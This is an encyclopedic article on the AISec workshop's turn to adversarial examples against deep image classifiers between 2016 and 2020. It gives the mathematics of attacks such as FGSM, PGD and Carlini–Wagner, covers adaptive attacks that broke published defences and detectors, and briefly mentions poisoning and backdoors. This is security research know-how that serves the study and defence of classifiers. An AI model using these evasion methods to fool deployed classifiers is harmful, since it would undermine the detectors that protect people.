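# The AISec workshop and adversarial examples against deep networks, 2016 to 2020

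## How the workshop's programme turned to deep networks

AISec, the ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security, is a one-day research meeting on problems that computer security and privacy share with machine learning. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) holds it each year alongside its Conference on Computer and Communications Security. The first workshop met in Alexandria, Virginia, on 27 October 2008, according to the computer-science bibliography dblp (*1st AISecCCS 2008*, 2008). ACM (2026) scheduled 39 papers for the nineteenth, in The Hague on 15 November 2026, and listed language models, autonomous agents and AI safety among the topics.

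In its first years, the workshop mainly covered spam filtering, intrusion detection and privacy. Between 2016 and 2020, part of the programme turned to adversarial examples against deep networks. A deep network is a model made of many layers of simple numerical units, and by then it was the usual tool for recognising images. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it.

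### Adversarial examples against image networks

The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. A tiny change to a photograph does not alter what the photograph shows, so one would expect a good classifier to keep the same label. Szegedy and colleagues went looking for changes that broke this expectation. Given an image x with m pixel values between 0 and 1, a classifier f and a wrong label l, they sought the smallest change r that produced the wrong label:

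minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean, or L2, length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Researchers call the size of the change its distortion. Finding the exact minimum is hard for a deep network, so Szegedy and colleagues instead minimised a weighted sum, c|r| + loss(x + r, l), and adjusted the weight c until the label changed. The loss term falls as the network favours the label l more strongly. The search worked for every image they tried on every network they studied. In one set of pictures, AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled every altered image "ostrich", although a person could hardly tell the altered images from the originals.

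Random noise does much less damage than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues tested both on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They made adversarial digits for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, with an average distortion of 0.065 per pixel, and that network misclassified all of them. A smaller network that had played no part in making the digits misclassified 20.3% of them. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, a larger change, caused no errors in either network. The larger network misclassified only 6.6% of the digits made on the smaller one. Still, some adversarial examples carried over even between networks trained on separate halves of the data, which is hard to explain as a quirk of one model.

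*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explained adversarial examples as the combined effect of many small changes. A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Suppose a greyscale image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, none of them fully black or white, and every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1. A positive score means "cat", and the image scores +0.5. An attacker changes each pixel by 0.01, a hundredth of the range from black to white, lowering it where the weight is positive and raising it where the weight is negative. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Together, the 784 changes lower it by 0.784, to −0.284, and the model no longer labels the image "cat". If the attacker had chosen each direction at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out and the score would typically have shifted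 by about 0.028.

In general, the score moves by εmn, where ε is the change to each pixel, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. No pixel changes by more than ε however large the image is, but the total effect grows with n. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and with the same weights, changing each value by one hundredth would move the score by about 150.

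A deep network is not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued, however, that the common designs behave almost linearly around any given input, because engineers choose designs that are easy to train. For the weights in the example they therefore substituted the gradient of the network's loss, which shows for each pixel whether raising it makes the loss J rise or fall:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

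Here θ stands for the network's parameters and y for the correct label, and the sign function keeps only the plus or minus of each entry. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes one step using one gradient, whereas the earlier search solved an optimisation problem for every image. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, one network they tested misclassified 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. With ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, a similar network had an error rate of 87.15%. A change of a quarter of the pixel range is visible, but Goodfellow and colleagues justified it on the ground that MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, so people can still read them easily.

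A fast attack also made adversarial training practical. In this defence, the developer generates adversarial examples during training and trains the network to classify them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the ordinary and adversarial images equal weight, and the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. That figure measures resistance to the same one-step attack used in training. The network's average confidence on the examples it still misclassified was 81.4%.

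*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenged the linear explanation. It examined how a network's output changes along a straight line from one input to another, and reported markedly more non-linearity in the FGSM direction than in a random one, the opposite of what the explanation assumes. FGSM works as an attack whether or not the linear explanation is right. Theorists are still studying the cause, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

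### Evasion research before deep networks

Security researchers had been studying deliberate attempts to fool classifiers for about a decade by then. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the first work to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that spammers could get past a linear filter by changing a few well-chosen words. The attack uses the same arithmetic as changing pixels to fool an image classifier. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that the field began in 2014, and their main evidence is AISec itself, which reached its tenth edition in 2017.

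The 2008 workshop included a position paper by Barreno and seven co-authors, *Open problems in the security of learning*. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), also an AISec paper, grew out of an invited talk by J. D. Tygar at the 2010 workshop. Huang and colleagues sorted attacks partly by whether the attacker can influence the training data. In their main example, the attacker sends a spam filter messages containing a whole dictionary of ordinary words. The filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam, and it then blocks so much legitimate mail that the user may switch it off. Attacks that corrupt training data in this way are now called poisoning. In the same scheme, an adversarial example is an "exploratory" attack that leaves the training data alone and gets a harmful item accepted as harmless.

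The closest forerunner is *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013. Its attack, like FGSM, follows a gradient. The classifier computes a score g(x), positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones, and the attacker lowers g(x) step by step while keeping the total change under a fixed limit. Biggio and colleagues tried the attack on malicious-PDF detectors that used keyword counts. Deleting keywords can break a PDF, so they allowed the attacker only to add them. Five to ten additions got almost every malicious file past a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time. An attacker without access to the detector did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 sample files and attacking that instead.

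Neural networks at first looked much harder to evade in these experiments. Biggio and colleagues traced this to a weakness of the attack, whose gradient descent stopped too early in flat regions of the network's score, where the gradient is close to zero. When they added a term that pulled the malicious file towards the features of legitimate ones, the attack evaded the networks far more often.

Biggio and Roli have a stake in the question of priority, since Biggio led the 2013 work and Roli co-authored it. Their account of priority holds up, though, because the 2013 paper already contains gradient attacks on neural networks and an altered MNIST digit. Szegedy and colleagues' separate contribution was to show that imperceptible changes to an image could change the label given by the best networks then available, and that the same examples worked across different networks. They had been trying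 to understand what image networks had learned, and had expected that changing a label would take a visible change to the object or its background.

The two groups also had different goals for an attack. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that flips the label, while Biggio and colleagues limited the size of the change and made the classifier as wrong as possible within that limit. Biggio and Roli argue that the smallest change shows how sensitive a model is, but that judging its security requires knowing the error rate at each limit.

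### What the attacker knows

An attack also depends on what the attacker knows about the target. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and parameters and can compute gradients directly, as FGSM requires. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the parameters and can use either a transfer attack or a query attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples on a substitute model and uses them against the real one. In a query attack, the attacker relies only on the outputs that the real model returns for chosen inputs. Biggio and Roli distinguish a "gray-box" case, in which the attacker lacks the parameters but knows the kind of model and the features it works on. They also warn against taking "black-box" too literally, because anyone who attacks an image classifier knows at least that the inputs are pixels and roughly what sort of pictures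 the developer trained it on.

An adaptive attack is one designed against the particular defence under test. Biggio and Roli illustrate the need for such attacks with a PDF malware detector that Šrndić and Laskov built in 2013, using a non-linear classifier, and attacked themselves. Their most aggressive attack succeeded for only 0.025% of the malicious files, and they thought the classifier's non-linearity protected it. But their attack was suited to linear classifiers. After Biggio and colleagues published the gradient attack, Šrndić and Laskov used it against non-linear PDF detectors and found them vulnerable.

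### The programmes from 2016 to 2020

The numbers of submitted and accepted papers come from ACM's *AISec'20* (2020) for most of the workshop's years, and from Afroz, Biggio and colleagues (2019), *Proceedings of the 12th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security*, for 2019. The table's last column starts in 2016 and gives the number of accepted full papers whose main subject is fooling a trained neural network through its inputs, or protecting a network against such inputs. It excludes papers on poisoning, which happens during training, and papers that only use a neural network to detect malware or intruders.

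| Year | Submitted | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Test-time attacks on neural networks, or defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 25 | 11 | 44% | – |
| 2016 | 38 | 12 | 32% | 0 or 1 |
| 2017 | 36 | 11 | 31% | 3 |
| 2018 | 32 | 9 | 28% | 3 |
| 2019 | 40 | 10 | 25% | 3 |
| 2020 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 6 |

In 2016, almost three years after Szegedy and colleagues had posted their results, the workshop had no paper on adversarial images. ACM (2016) grouped the twelve papers under data sets, machine learning in practice, foundations and privacy. Two came near the subject. One, *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks*, continued older research on a family of classifiers that includes support vector machines. The other presented DeepDGA, a neural network that generates domain names like those malware uses to contact its operators, paired with a detector for such names. The table says "0 or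 1" because DeepDGA's names are meant to get past a detector but are generated from scratch rather than by altering existing inputs. Judging by the titles in dblp's *9th AISec@CCS 2016* (2016), network traffic, Android applications and the anonymity of social networks were more typical topics.

A year later, the workshop had a session called "Deep Learning". dblp's *10th AISec@CCS 2017* (2017) lists four papers in it, three of them on adversarial examples: Carlini and Wagner's study of ten methods for detecting such examples, the query attack ZOO, and a defence by Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat. The fourth, by Muñoz-González and colleagues, was on poisoning, the corruption of training data. They looked for the training examples that would most harm a model trained on them, and kept the computation manageable by running the training steps in reverse to work out each example's effect. Two other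 papers that year dealt with defences against poisoning, so the programme had as many papers on poisoning as on adversarial examples.

From 2018 the workshop had a session called adversarial machine learning. ACM's *AISec ’18* (2018) lists three papers in it, on evading hate-speech detectors, reducing the number of queries an attacker needs, and attacking defences that hide a model's gradients. The table includes the hate-speech paper because some of the detectors it attacks are neural networks. dblp's *12th AISec@CCS 2019* (2019) also lists three papers in the session, on black-box attacks, a form of adversarial training, and models given inputs from outside their known categories.

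The adversarial session grew to four papers in 2020, and related work appeared in other sessions. The programme in ACM's *AISec'20* (2020) lists two papers on evading neural malware detectors under "Malware Detection". One reports on a contest between attackers and defenders of malware classifiers, and the other on disguising the encrypted traffic between malware and its operators. A third paper, in the session on security and privacy, proposes a remedy for backdoors, a kind of poisoning that makes a network misclassify only inputs with a particular mark. Six of the eleven papers qualify under the counting rule, or five without a study of authentication by mouse movements, which mainly advocates a simpler replay attack and uses adversarial machine learning for comparison.

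Submissions did not boom as the topics changed. The one large jump, from 25 to 38, came in 2016, before the change. After that the number moved between 28 and 40, and the year with the most adversarial papers had the fewest submissions of the five years. Research on adversarial examples was booming elsewhere. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 preprints on countermeasures in two years. The subject did not take over the workshop quickly, either. Of the 30 papers accepted from 2017 to 2019, 21 were about other topics, such as malware, fraud, privacy-preserving training or finding software bugs.

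The topics of rejected submissions are not public, so the shift can be traced only through the papers AISec accepted, which reflect reviewers' choices as well as what researchers submitted. If the workshop accepted three adversarial papers a year, for example, the committee might have received only a few or chosen them from many.

### Calls for papers, rival workshops and organisers

The workshop's own descriptions changed later than its programme. As early as the call for 2014, ACM (2014) warned that adversaries may try to mislead learning systems. ACM's *AISec 2017* (2017) listed "Adversarial Learning" first among its topics but did not mention "deep learning", although the submissions it invited led to the "Deep Learning" session. By 2019 the organisers had added a sentence to the standing text about the spread of deep learning techniques "whose security properties are difficult to reason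 about directly" (Afroz, Biggio and colleagues, *AISec'19*, 2019). The welcome message in the proceedings barely changed between 2016 and 2020, when its list of the workshop's typical subjects gained only the word "malware".

Researchers with a paper on adversarial examples soon had other places to send it. The organisers' summary of the 2017 workshop, *10th International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISec 2017)* (2017), describes AISec as the primary venue for research on "secure learning". On 24 May 2018, a new workshop met alongside the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, another leading security conference. IEEE's *1st Deep Learning and Security Workshop* (2018) lists 21 accepted papers, at least seven of them on adversarial examples; AISec had three on the subject that year. Goodfellow gave one of the keynotes, and the best paper award went to Carlini and Wagner,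 who had presented their study of detectors at AISec the previous November. The new workshop's first call for papers was mostly about using deep learning for security, but the 2019 call gave equal place to attacks on the networks themselves. Nemesis (2018), a workshop devoted to adversarial machine learning, invited papers on transfer between models and on ways to measure robustness. This competition may be why AISec's submissions stayed flat, although the figures alone cannot establish it.

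People from the older evasion research helped run AISec throughout. Biggio co-organised the 2017 workshop, chaired the adversarial session in 2018 and co-edited the 2019 proceedings. Ambra Demontis, a co-author of the 2016 paper on kernel machines, co-wrote the summary of the 2020 workshop (Afroz, Carlini and Demontis, 2020, in *AISec'20*). Nicholas Carlini, known for breaking defences that others had published, came from the newer work on deep networks. Carlini sat on the programme committee in 2017 and co-chaired the workshop in 2019 and 2020. In 2020 Carlini also chaired the adversarial session, where three of the four papers tested or proposed defences.

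## Proposing a defence and measuring its strength

Researchers who propose a defence usually explain why it should work, add it to a network, and measure how well the network holds up under known attacks. Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017) did all three in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, which they presented at AISec on 3 November 2017. Less than three weeks later, two other researchers tested the same defence with a stronger attack and got a very different result.

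Zantedeschi and colleagues at IBM Research in Ireland wanted a defence that would work against many kinds of attack and add little computation to training. They both capped the output of each unit in an ordinary image classifier and trained the classifier on images with random noise added.

### The bounded ReLU

Each unit in a deep network adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through an activation function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its output therefore has no upper limit. Zantedeschi and colleagues argued that this lets errors accumulate. An attacker's change to the pixels slightly alters the outputs of the first layer, the second layer may enlarge the difference, and so may each layer after it. If every layer enlarged the difference by half, it would be 7.6 times as large after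 five layers. The bounded ReLU stops each unit's output at a chosen value t:

f(x) = 0 if x < 0; x if 0 ≤ x < t; t if x ≥ t

Zantedeschi and colleagues set the cap t to 1, the top of the pixel range. A much lower cap would block useful signals, and a much higher one would make the function behave like an ordinary ReLU. The cap affects only the units that reach it, so a unit whose output rises from 0.4 to 0.5 still passes on the whole change.

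They tested the accumulation argument against a rival explanation, that attacks work by switching off units that should be active. They reasoned that if the rival were right, a residual network should resist attacks better, because its shortcuts carry the outputs of earlier layers past later ones, and the cap should do harm. They attacked both kinds of network with FGSM on MNIST, changing each pixel by 0.1. The residual network classified 61.88% of the images correctly, compared with 73.88% for the plain network, and the cap raised the plain network's accuracy to 87.74%. These results fit the accumulation argument. However, the cap lowered the residual network's accuracy to 58.51%, which the argument does not predict. In their remaining experiments, they defended only the plain network.

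They also offered a mathematical argument. For a network F with ordinary ReLUs, a change Δx to the input can move the output by at most M‖Δx‖, where M is a product of constants, one for each layer, that depend on the learned weights. With the bounded ReLU they gave a limit that does not depend on the weights:

‖F(x) − F(x + Δx)‖ ≤ t‖**1**‖

Here **1** is a vector of ones, with one entry for each output. Zantedeschi and colleagues did not calculate the limit for their own networks, but with ten classes and t = 1, t‖**1**‖ is √10, or about 3.16. The network's outputs are probabilities that add up to 1, and two such lists can be at most √2, or about 1.41, apart, which is the distance between complete certainty in one class and complete certainty in another. The limit of 3.16 therefore holds for every ten-class network of this kind, whether or not it is defended.

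Applying the limit to an earlier layer does not help. Such a layer usually has many more than ten units, which makes the limit larger. The limit also does not shrink as the attacker's change gets smaller, whereas the older limit, M‖Δx‖, does, and the older limit holds for bounded ReLUs too. A label can also flip when the output barely moves. If two classes have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, swapping them moves the output by less than 0.03, so the case for the bounded ReLU depended on the experiments.

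### Training on noisy images

For the second part of the defence, Zantedeschi and colleagues made ten noisy copies of every training image, each with the original label. They drew the noise for each pixel from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation σ of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10. The network then learned to minimise its average loss over the noise:

minimise over θ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ E_{Δx ~ N(0, σ²)} J(θ, x + Δx, y)

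They contrasted training on Gaussian noise with adversarial training, which typically adds one altered copy of each image and so strengthens the network in only one direction around that image. Random noise covers many directions. They also expected the network's confidence to fall gradually with distance from a training image, because small Gaussian changes are more common than large ones. On two toy data sets, concentric circles and interlocking half-moons, noise training gave smoother confidence levels than the adversarial methods they tried.

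Adding noise to an image also takes less computation than making an adversarial example. A noisy copy needs only random numbers, while even FGSM has to run each image forward and backward through the network to obtain a gradient, and must do so again as the network changes during training. The total computation may not be lower, though, because ten noisy copies per image leave about eleven times as many images to process in each pass through the data.

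### The results at the workshop

Zantedeschi and colleagues measured both accuracy and how large a change the attacker needed, arguing that an attack hardly counts if the altered image no longer looks legitimate. Their robustness score is the size of the smallest change that alters the network's predicted label under a given attack, divided by the L2 norm of the image and averaged over the images. They estimated it by applying FGSM in small increments until the label changed.

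The score rose from 0.202 for the undefended network to 0.471 with both parts of the defence. These figures appear to be for MNIST, although their table does not name the data set. Adversarial training with FGSM reached only 0.226. Noise training with ordinary ReLUs scored 0.440, so it accounted for most of the gain. Adding the cap raised the score a little further but reduced accuracy under the same attack from 73.96% to 69.56%. It also made the loss more sensitive to small changes in the input than it was in the undefended network, whereas noise training alone had made it much less sensitive.

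The defence had mixed results against transfer attacks. Zantedeschi and colleagues made adversarial examples on an undefended residual network and used them against the plain network with each defence. On MNIST, noise training helped under all five attacks. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Attack | No defence | Noise training | Noise training and bounded ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
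| FGSM | 51.55 | 59.96 | 55.65 |
| Random step, then FGSM | 57.22 | 71.93 | 69.43 |
| DeepFool | 77.76 | 76.80 | 74.97 |
| JSMA | 76.85 | 76.45 | 74.73 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 77.79 | 76.61 | 74.78 |

DeepFool repeatedly steps towards the nearest point where the label would change, and JSMA alters the most influential pixels one at a time. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest distortion that produces a chosen wrong label. Under these three attacks, the undefended network did slightly better than the defended ones. All three aim for small changes, so their examples may have had little effect on any network but the one they came from. If so, the last three rows mostly show how well each network classifies ordinary images. Zantedeschi and colleagues wrote that their methods consistently made the model more robust on CIFAR-10 than the other defences did. That holds for noise training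 alone, although the undefended network did even better under these three attacks.

In their main experiments, Zantedeschi and colleagues ran FGSM and its randomised version directly on the defended network, but they tested the strongest attack, Carlini–Wagner, only with adversarial examples transferred from an undefended network.

### The break

On 22 November 2017, 19 days after the workshop, the missing test appeared. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, ran their attack on the defended network without modifying it. They could not obtain the original code, so they rebuilt the defence from its description. They then took the first 1,000 test images of each data set and chose a wrong label for each at random. The attack succeeded every time. The table gives the mean L2 distortion it needed:

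| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2.04 | 0.56 |
| Bounded ReLU | 2.14 | 0.58 |
| Noise training | 2.66 | 0.66 |
| Both | 2.58 | 0.67 |

The full defence forced the attacker to make changes 26% larger on MNIST and 20% larger on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, noise training did slightly better without the bounded ReLU.

The original measurement had suggested that an attacker would need changes 2.3 times as large. The two scores are in different units, because only one divides the change by the length of the image. A typical MNIST digit has an L2 length of a little over 9, so a score of 0.471 corresponds to a change of roughly 4.3, well above the 2.58 that Carlini and Wagner needed. Their task was also harder, because they had to produce one particular wrong label, while FGSM could produce any wrong label. Some of the difference may come from rebuilding the defence, but most of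 it probably comes from the attacks. The original score measured how much harder the defence made attacks with FGSM, which changes every pixel by the same amount and can therefore miss much smaller changes that would also work.

Training on noise may have helped so little because the noise moved images much less than the attack did in the direction that mattered. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 on each of 784 pixels has a typical L2 length of 8.4 before clipping to the allowed pixel range, several times the distortion that fooled the undefended network. But the noise is spread over 784 directions, and it typically moves an MNIST image by only 0.3 along any one of them. The attack moved MNIST images by 2.04 in a direction chosen to fool the network. The corresponding figures for CIFAR-10 are 0.05 and 0.56.

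Zantedeschi and colleagues acknowledged that defending against adversarial examples is hard and did not promise perfect security. Their main claim was that their defence would make successful attacks visible. Nicolae (2017) repeated this claim in a talk on 10 November, *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Examples for Deep Neural Networks*, with pictures made using FGSM, DeepFool and JSMA. Carlini and Wagner described the claim fairly and tested it. They found that the defence made attacks slightly harder, but that the adversarial examples were no easier to see than those against an undefended network.

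### What became of noise training

Training on noise later found a firmer use in randomized smoothing, a method that adds noise when the network is in use as well. The user makes many noisy copies of an input, runs each through the network, and takes the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* proved that this answer cannot change as long as the attacker's change stays within a certain L2 distance. If a noisy copy receives the winning label with probability p, the distance is

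R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. The network has to recognise noisy images for p to be high, which is why developers train it on them. The guarantee covers every attack within the distance, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Lecuyer and colleagues had proposed randomized smoothing as a provable defence before this result. There is no sign that either group took the idea from Zantedeschi and colleagues, and training on noise was already an old technique in 2017.

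*Position* (2025) points out that such a guarantee concerns only whether the label stays the same. The label may be wrong to begin with, and an image that an attacker has already altered can also receive a guarantee.

The IBM group's software probably had more influence than its defence. In the November talk, Nicolae announced that the group would soon release its library of attacks and defences, then called "nemesis". The library seems to have become IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which is open source and widely used, and whose authors include Nicolae, Rawat and Zantedeschi.

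### Three later defences at AISec

Zantedeschi and colleagues had found adversarial training ineffective, but the main version they tested used one-step FGSM examples. A stronger version, which Madry and colleagues introduced in 2017, held up much better. For each training image it looks for the permitted change δ that raises the loss most, and then adjusts the network to lower the loss on that worst case:

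minimise over θ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over permitted δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The search uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small FGSM steps and moves the image back inside the permitted range whenever a step leaves it. The drawback is that the network makes more mistakes on ordinary images. In one of Madry and colleagues' models, the error rate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images rose from 6.3% to 21.6%.

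Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, tried to reduce the errors that adversarial training adds on unaltered images by training on blends of images. If a blend is 70% one image and 30% another, the loss weights their labels by 0.7 and 0.3. Each training step computes the loss on blends of ordinary images, makes adversarial examples with seven steps of PGD, computes the loss on blends of those, and averages the two losses. In the extended version of the paper, the error rate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was 4.43% with ordinary training, 12.32% with adversarial training, and 6.45% with adversarial training on blends. Blending hardly changed resistance to attack. Under 20 steps of PGD, with each colour value allowed to move by up to 8 of its 255 levels, both adversarially trained networks misclassified about 55% of the images.

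Lamb and colleagues thought that adversarial training made the network's internal features retain too much incidental detail. To test this, they trained a small network to predict random labels from those features, which it could do only by memorising details of individual images. It learned 97% of 10,000 random labels from the features of an adversarially trained network, but 71% when adversarial training also blended internal features.

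They also checked their results more thoroughly than Zantedeschi and colleagues had. They ran PGD directly on the defended network for up to 1,000 steps, and the results barely changed after the first 100. Transfer attacks were weaker than direct ones, as expected if the direct attack is working properly. But on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, one version of the method did worse than plain adversarial training on the same type of network, misclassifying 58.4% of images under 20 steps of PGD compared with 53.5%.

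At the 2020 workshop, An Ju and David Wagner (a co-author of the 2017 break) presented E-ABS, a defence that extends "analysis by synthesis", which *Robust Perception through Analysis by Synthesis* (2018) had introduced for MNIST. Analysis by synthesis trains a model of what the images in each class look like and picks the class whose model best accounts for the input, whereas an ordinary classifier learns features that separate the classes. A few altered pixels should not make a picture of a 3 look like a plausible 8. The 2018 paper also gave a reason to distrust success on MNIST. The digits are almost purely black and white, so rounding each pixel to black or white removes most changes smaller than half the range.

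According to the abstract that ACM published, the original method failed on harder data sets, but E-ABS outperformed both that method and adversarial training on SVHN and a set of traffic signs. Ju's doctoral thesis, *Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification*, describes two difficulties that remained with the more varied photographs in CIFAR-10 and in ImageNet, a large collection. A powerful model of one class can also reproduce images from outside that class, which makes it unreliable for deciding which images belong to the class. Similarity between two complex images is also hard to define. The thesis proposes remedies for both difficulties, along with a method that uses randomized smoothing to build on ordinary classifiers.

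The third defence, the Certifiable Taboo Trap, tries to detect and reject adversarial examples. Shumailov, Zhao, Mullins and Anderson presented it at the same workshop. It builds on their earlier Taboo Trap, which trains a network to keep its internal activations within set limits on ordinary inputs and treats any input that breaks those limits as an attack. The new version was meant to guarantee detection for changes of certain sizes. In February, *Towards Certifiable Adversarial Sample Detection* (2020) stated that the system "can provide certifiable guarantees" under a reasonable assumption. The abstract in the November proceedings was more cautious, adding the words "in theory".

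Shumailov and colleagues reported few false alarms and better results than defences that only make the network more robust. The results are not fully comparable, because a detector succeeds by rejecting an altered image, while a robust classifier has to label it correctly. *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection* notes that adaptive attacks had already broken most detectors, and gives this as a reason to require proofs. Its method adds an "abstain" answer to the classifier and trains the two together.

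### The level of adversarial training in 2026

Of the approaches in these papers, adversarial training has the clearest record of progress, because researchers still compare their models on the same data. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses a fixed set of strong attacks called AutoAttack to measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 73.71% against changes of up to 8 of the 255 levels. Bartoldson and colleagues published this model in 2024. It is a very large network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June. In 2019, Lamb and colleagues' network reached about 45% at the same limit, under a weaker attack.

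Another entry, MeanSparse, had a higher AutoAttack score of 75.28%. It takes Bartoldson and colleagues' trained network and adds an operation that suppresses small variations in the internal features. An attack that works around this operation lowered the figure to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks the model second.

Robust models are still less accurate than ordinary models on unaltered images. The leading robust model misclassifies 6.32% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, almost the same as Lamb and colleagues' 6.45%. Ordinary models have meanwhile improved a great deal, and *VanillaBench* (2026) gives a median error rate of 0.56% for the ten best. Some of that gap comes from differences in network design, but *VanillaBench* also found that robust models were substantially less accurate than ordinary models with matching designs.

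## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat presented their defence in the same session as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), which tested ten detectors of adversarial examples. Researchers had turned to detection because they could not get networks to label adversarial examples correctly. Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten, although two detectors nearly doubled the distortion an attacker needed on MNIST.

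### The Carlini–Wagner attack

The attack starts from an image x and a wrong label t, and looks for a nearby image x′ that the network labels t. It adjusts the pixels in small steps, following the gradient, to solve

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x′)

The first term is the squared distortion. The second measures how far the network is from giving the label t:

ℓ(x′) = max( [largest Z(x′)ᵢ with i ≠ t] − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

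Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i, the network's raw score before it converts scores into probabilities. Suppose the attacker wants a network to label a 7 as a 3, and the logits are 9 for "7" and 4 for "3". Then ℓ is 5, and it falls to 0 when the two logits are equal. If κ is 0, pushing "3" further ahead doesn't lower ℓ any more, and the search mainly reduces the distortion. With a larger κ, the search continues until "3" leads by that margin. These high-confidence examples need more distortion but transfer better to other networks.

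The constant c sets how much changing the label counts relative to keeping the distortion small. If c is too small, the best solution barely changes the image and leaves its label the same. If c is too large, the search returns a larger change than necessary. The attack finds a good value of c by binary search.

No value of c would work well if the loss used probabilities instead of logits. In a network with two classes whose logits are ten points apart, raising the lower logit increases that class's probability at a rate of only about 0.00005 per point. When the logits are level, the rate is 0.25, more than 5,000 times as high. A value of c large enough to start the search would later make the distortion term negligible. With logits, ℓ falls by one point for each point the target class gains, throughout the search.

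### Three tests and ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner considered three attackers. The first does not know that a detector is present and runs a strong attack on the undefended network. A detector that misses these examples has already failed. The second knows everything, including the detector's parameters, and designs a loss that covers both the classifier and the detector. The third knows the method but not the parameters, so it trains a substitute on separate data and transfers attacks from it. This third test is informative only if the detector stops the first attacker but not the second.

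The ten detectors came from seven papers, two by Hendrycks and Gimpel and by Li and Li, and five by Grosse, Gong, Metzen, Bhagoji and Feinman, each with colleagues. In the table, distortion is the mean L2 distance, which was 2.05 for an undefended network on MNIST. A false alarm is an ordinary image that the detector rejects, and a dash means Carlini and Wagner gave no result.

| Detector | What it does | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knows everything |
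|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse: extra class | Adds an "adversarial" class to the classifier | Catches 98.5% on MNIST | Distortion 2.26 on MNIST |
| Gong | Checks the image with a second network | 98% accurate on MNIST | Distortion 2.31 on MNIST |
| Metzen | Checks the classifier's inner layers with a second network | Catches 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Distortion rises from 0.169 to 0.227 on CIFAR-10 |
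| Hendrycks and Gimpel | Looks for unusual principal components | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Fails if the attacker avoids those components |
| Bhagoji | Classifies from the leading principal components only | – | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Li and Li: inner layers | Checks principal components of the inner layers | False alarms of 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10 | – |
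| Grosse: sets | Compares whole sets of images statistically | Misses sets of 100 on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10 | – |
| Feinman: density | Checks whether inner features are typical of the label | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Distortion 3.81 on MNIST |
| Feinman: dropout | Checks whether the output varies when units switch off at random | Catches 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | Distortion 3.68 on MNIST and 1.1 on CIFAR-10 |
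| Li and Li: blur | Blurs the image before classifying it | Corrects 80% of low-confidence examples on MNIST | No increase in distortion |

Keeping the parameters secret helped very little. Against Grosse and colleagues' extra-class defence, an attacker with a substitute model trained on half the data succeeded 98% of the time, with a mean distortion of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for the same kind of transfer attack on an undefended network. Against the density detector, an attacker who held only 5% of the training data, none of it used by the defender, did as well as one who knew everything.

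### Three detectors in detail

Gong and colleagues' second network gives each image a score D, positive if the image looks adversarial and negative if it looks ordinary. The attacker therefore has to fool two networks at once. Carlini and Wagner merged them into a single function with eleven classes. The first ten scores are the classifier's logits, and the eleventh, for "adversarial", is

(D(x) + 1) × (the largest logit)

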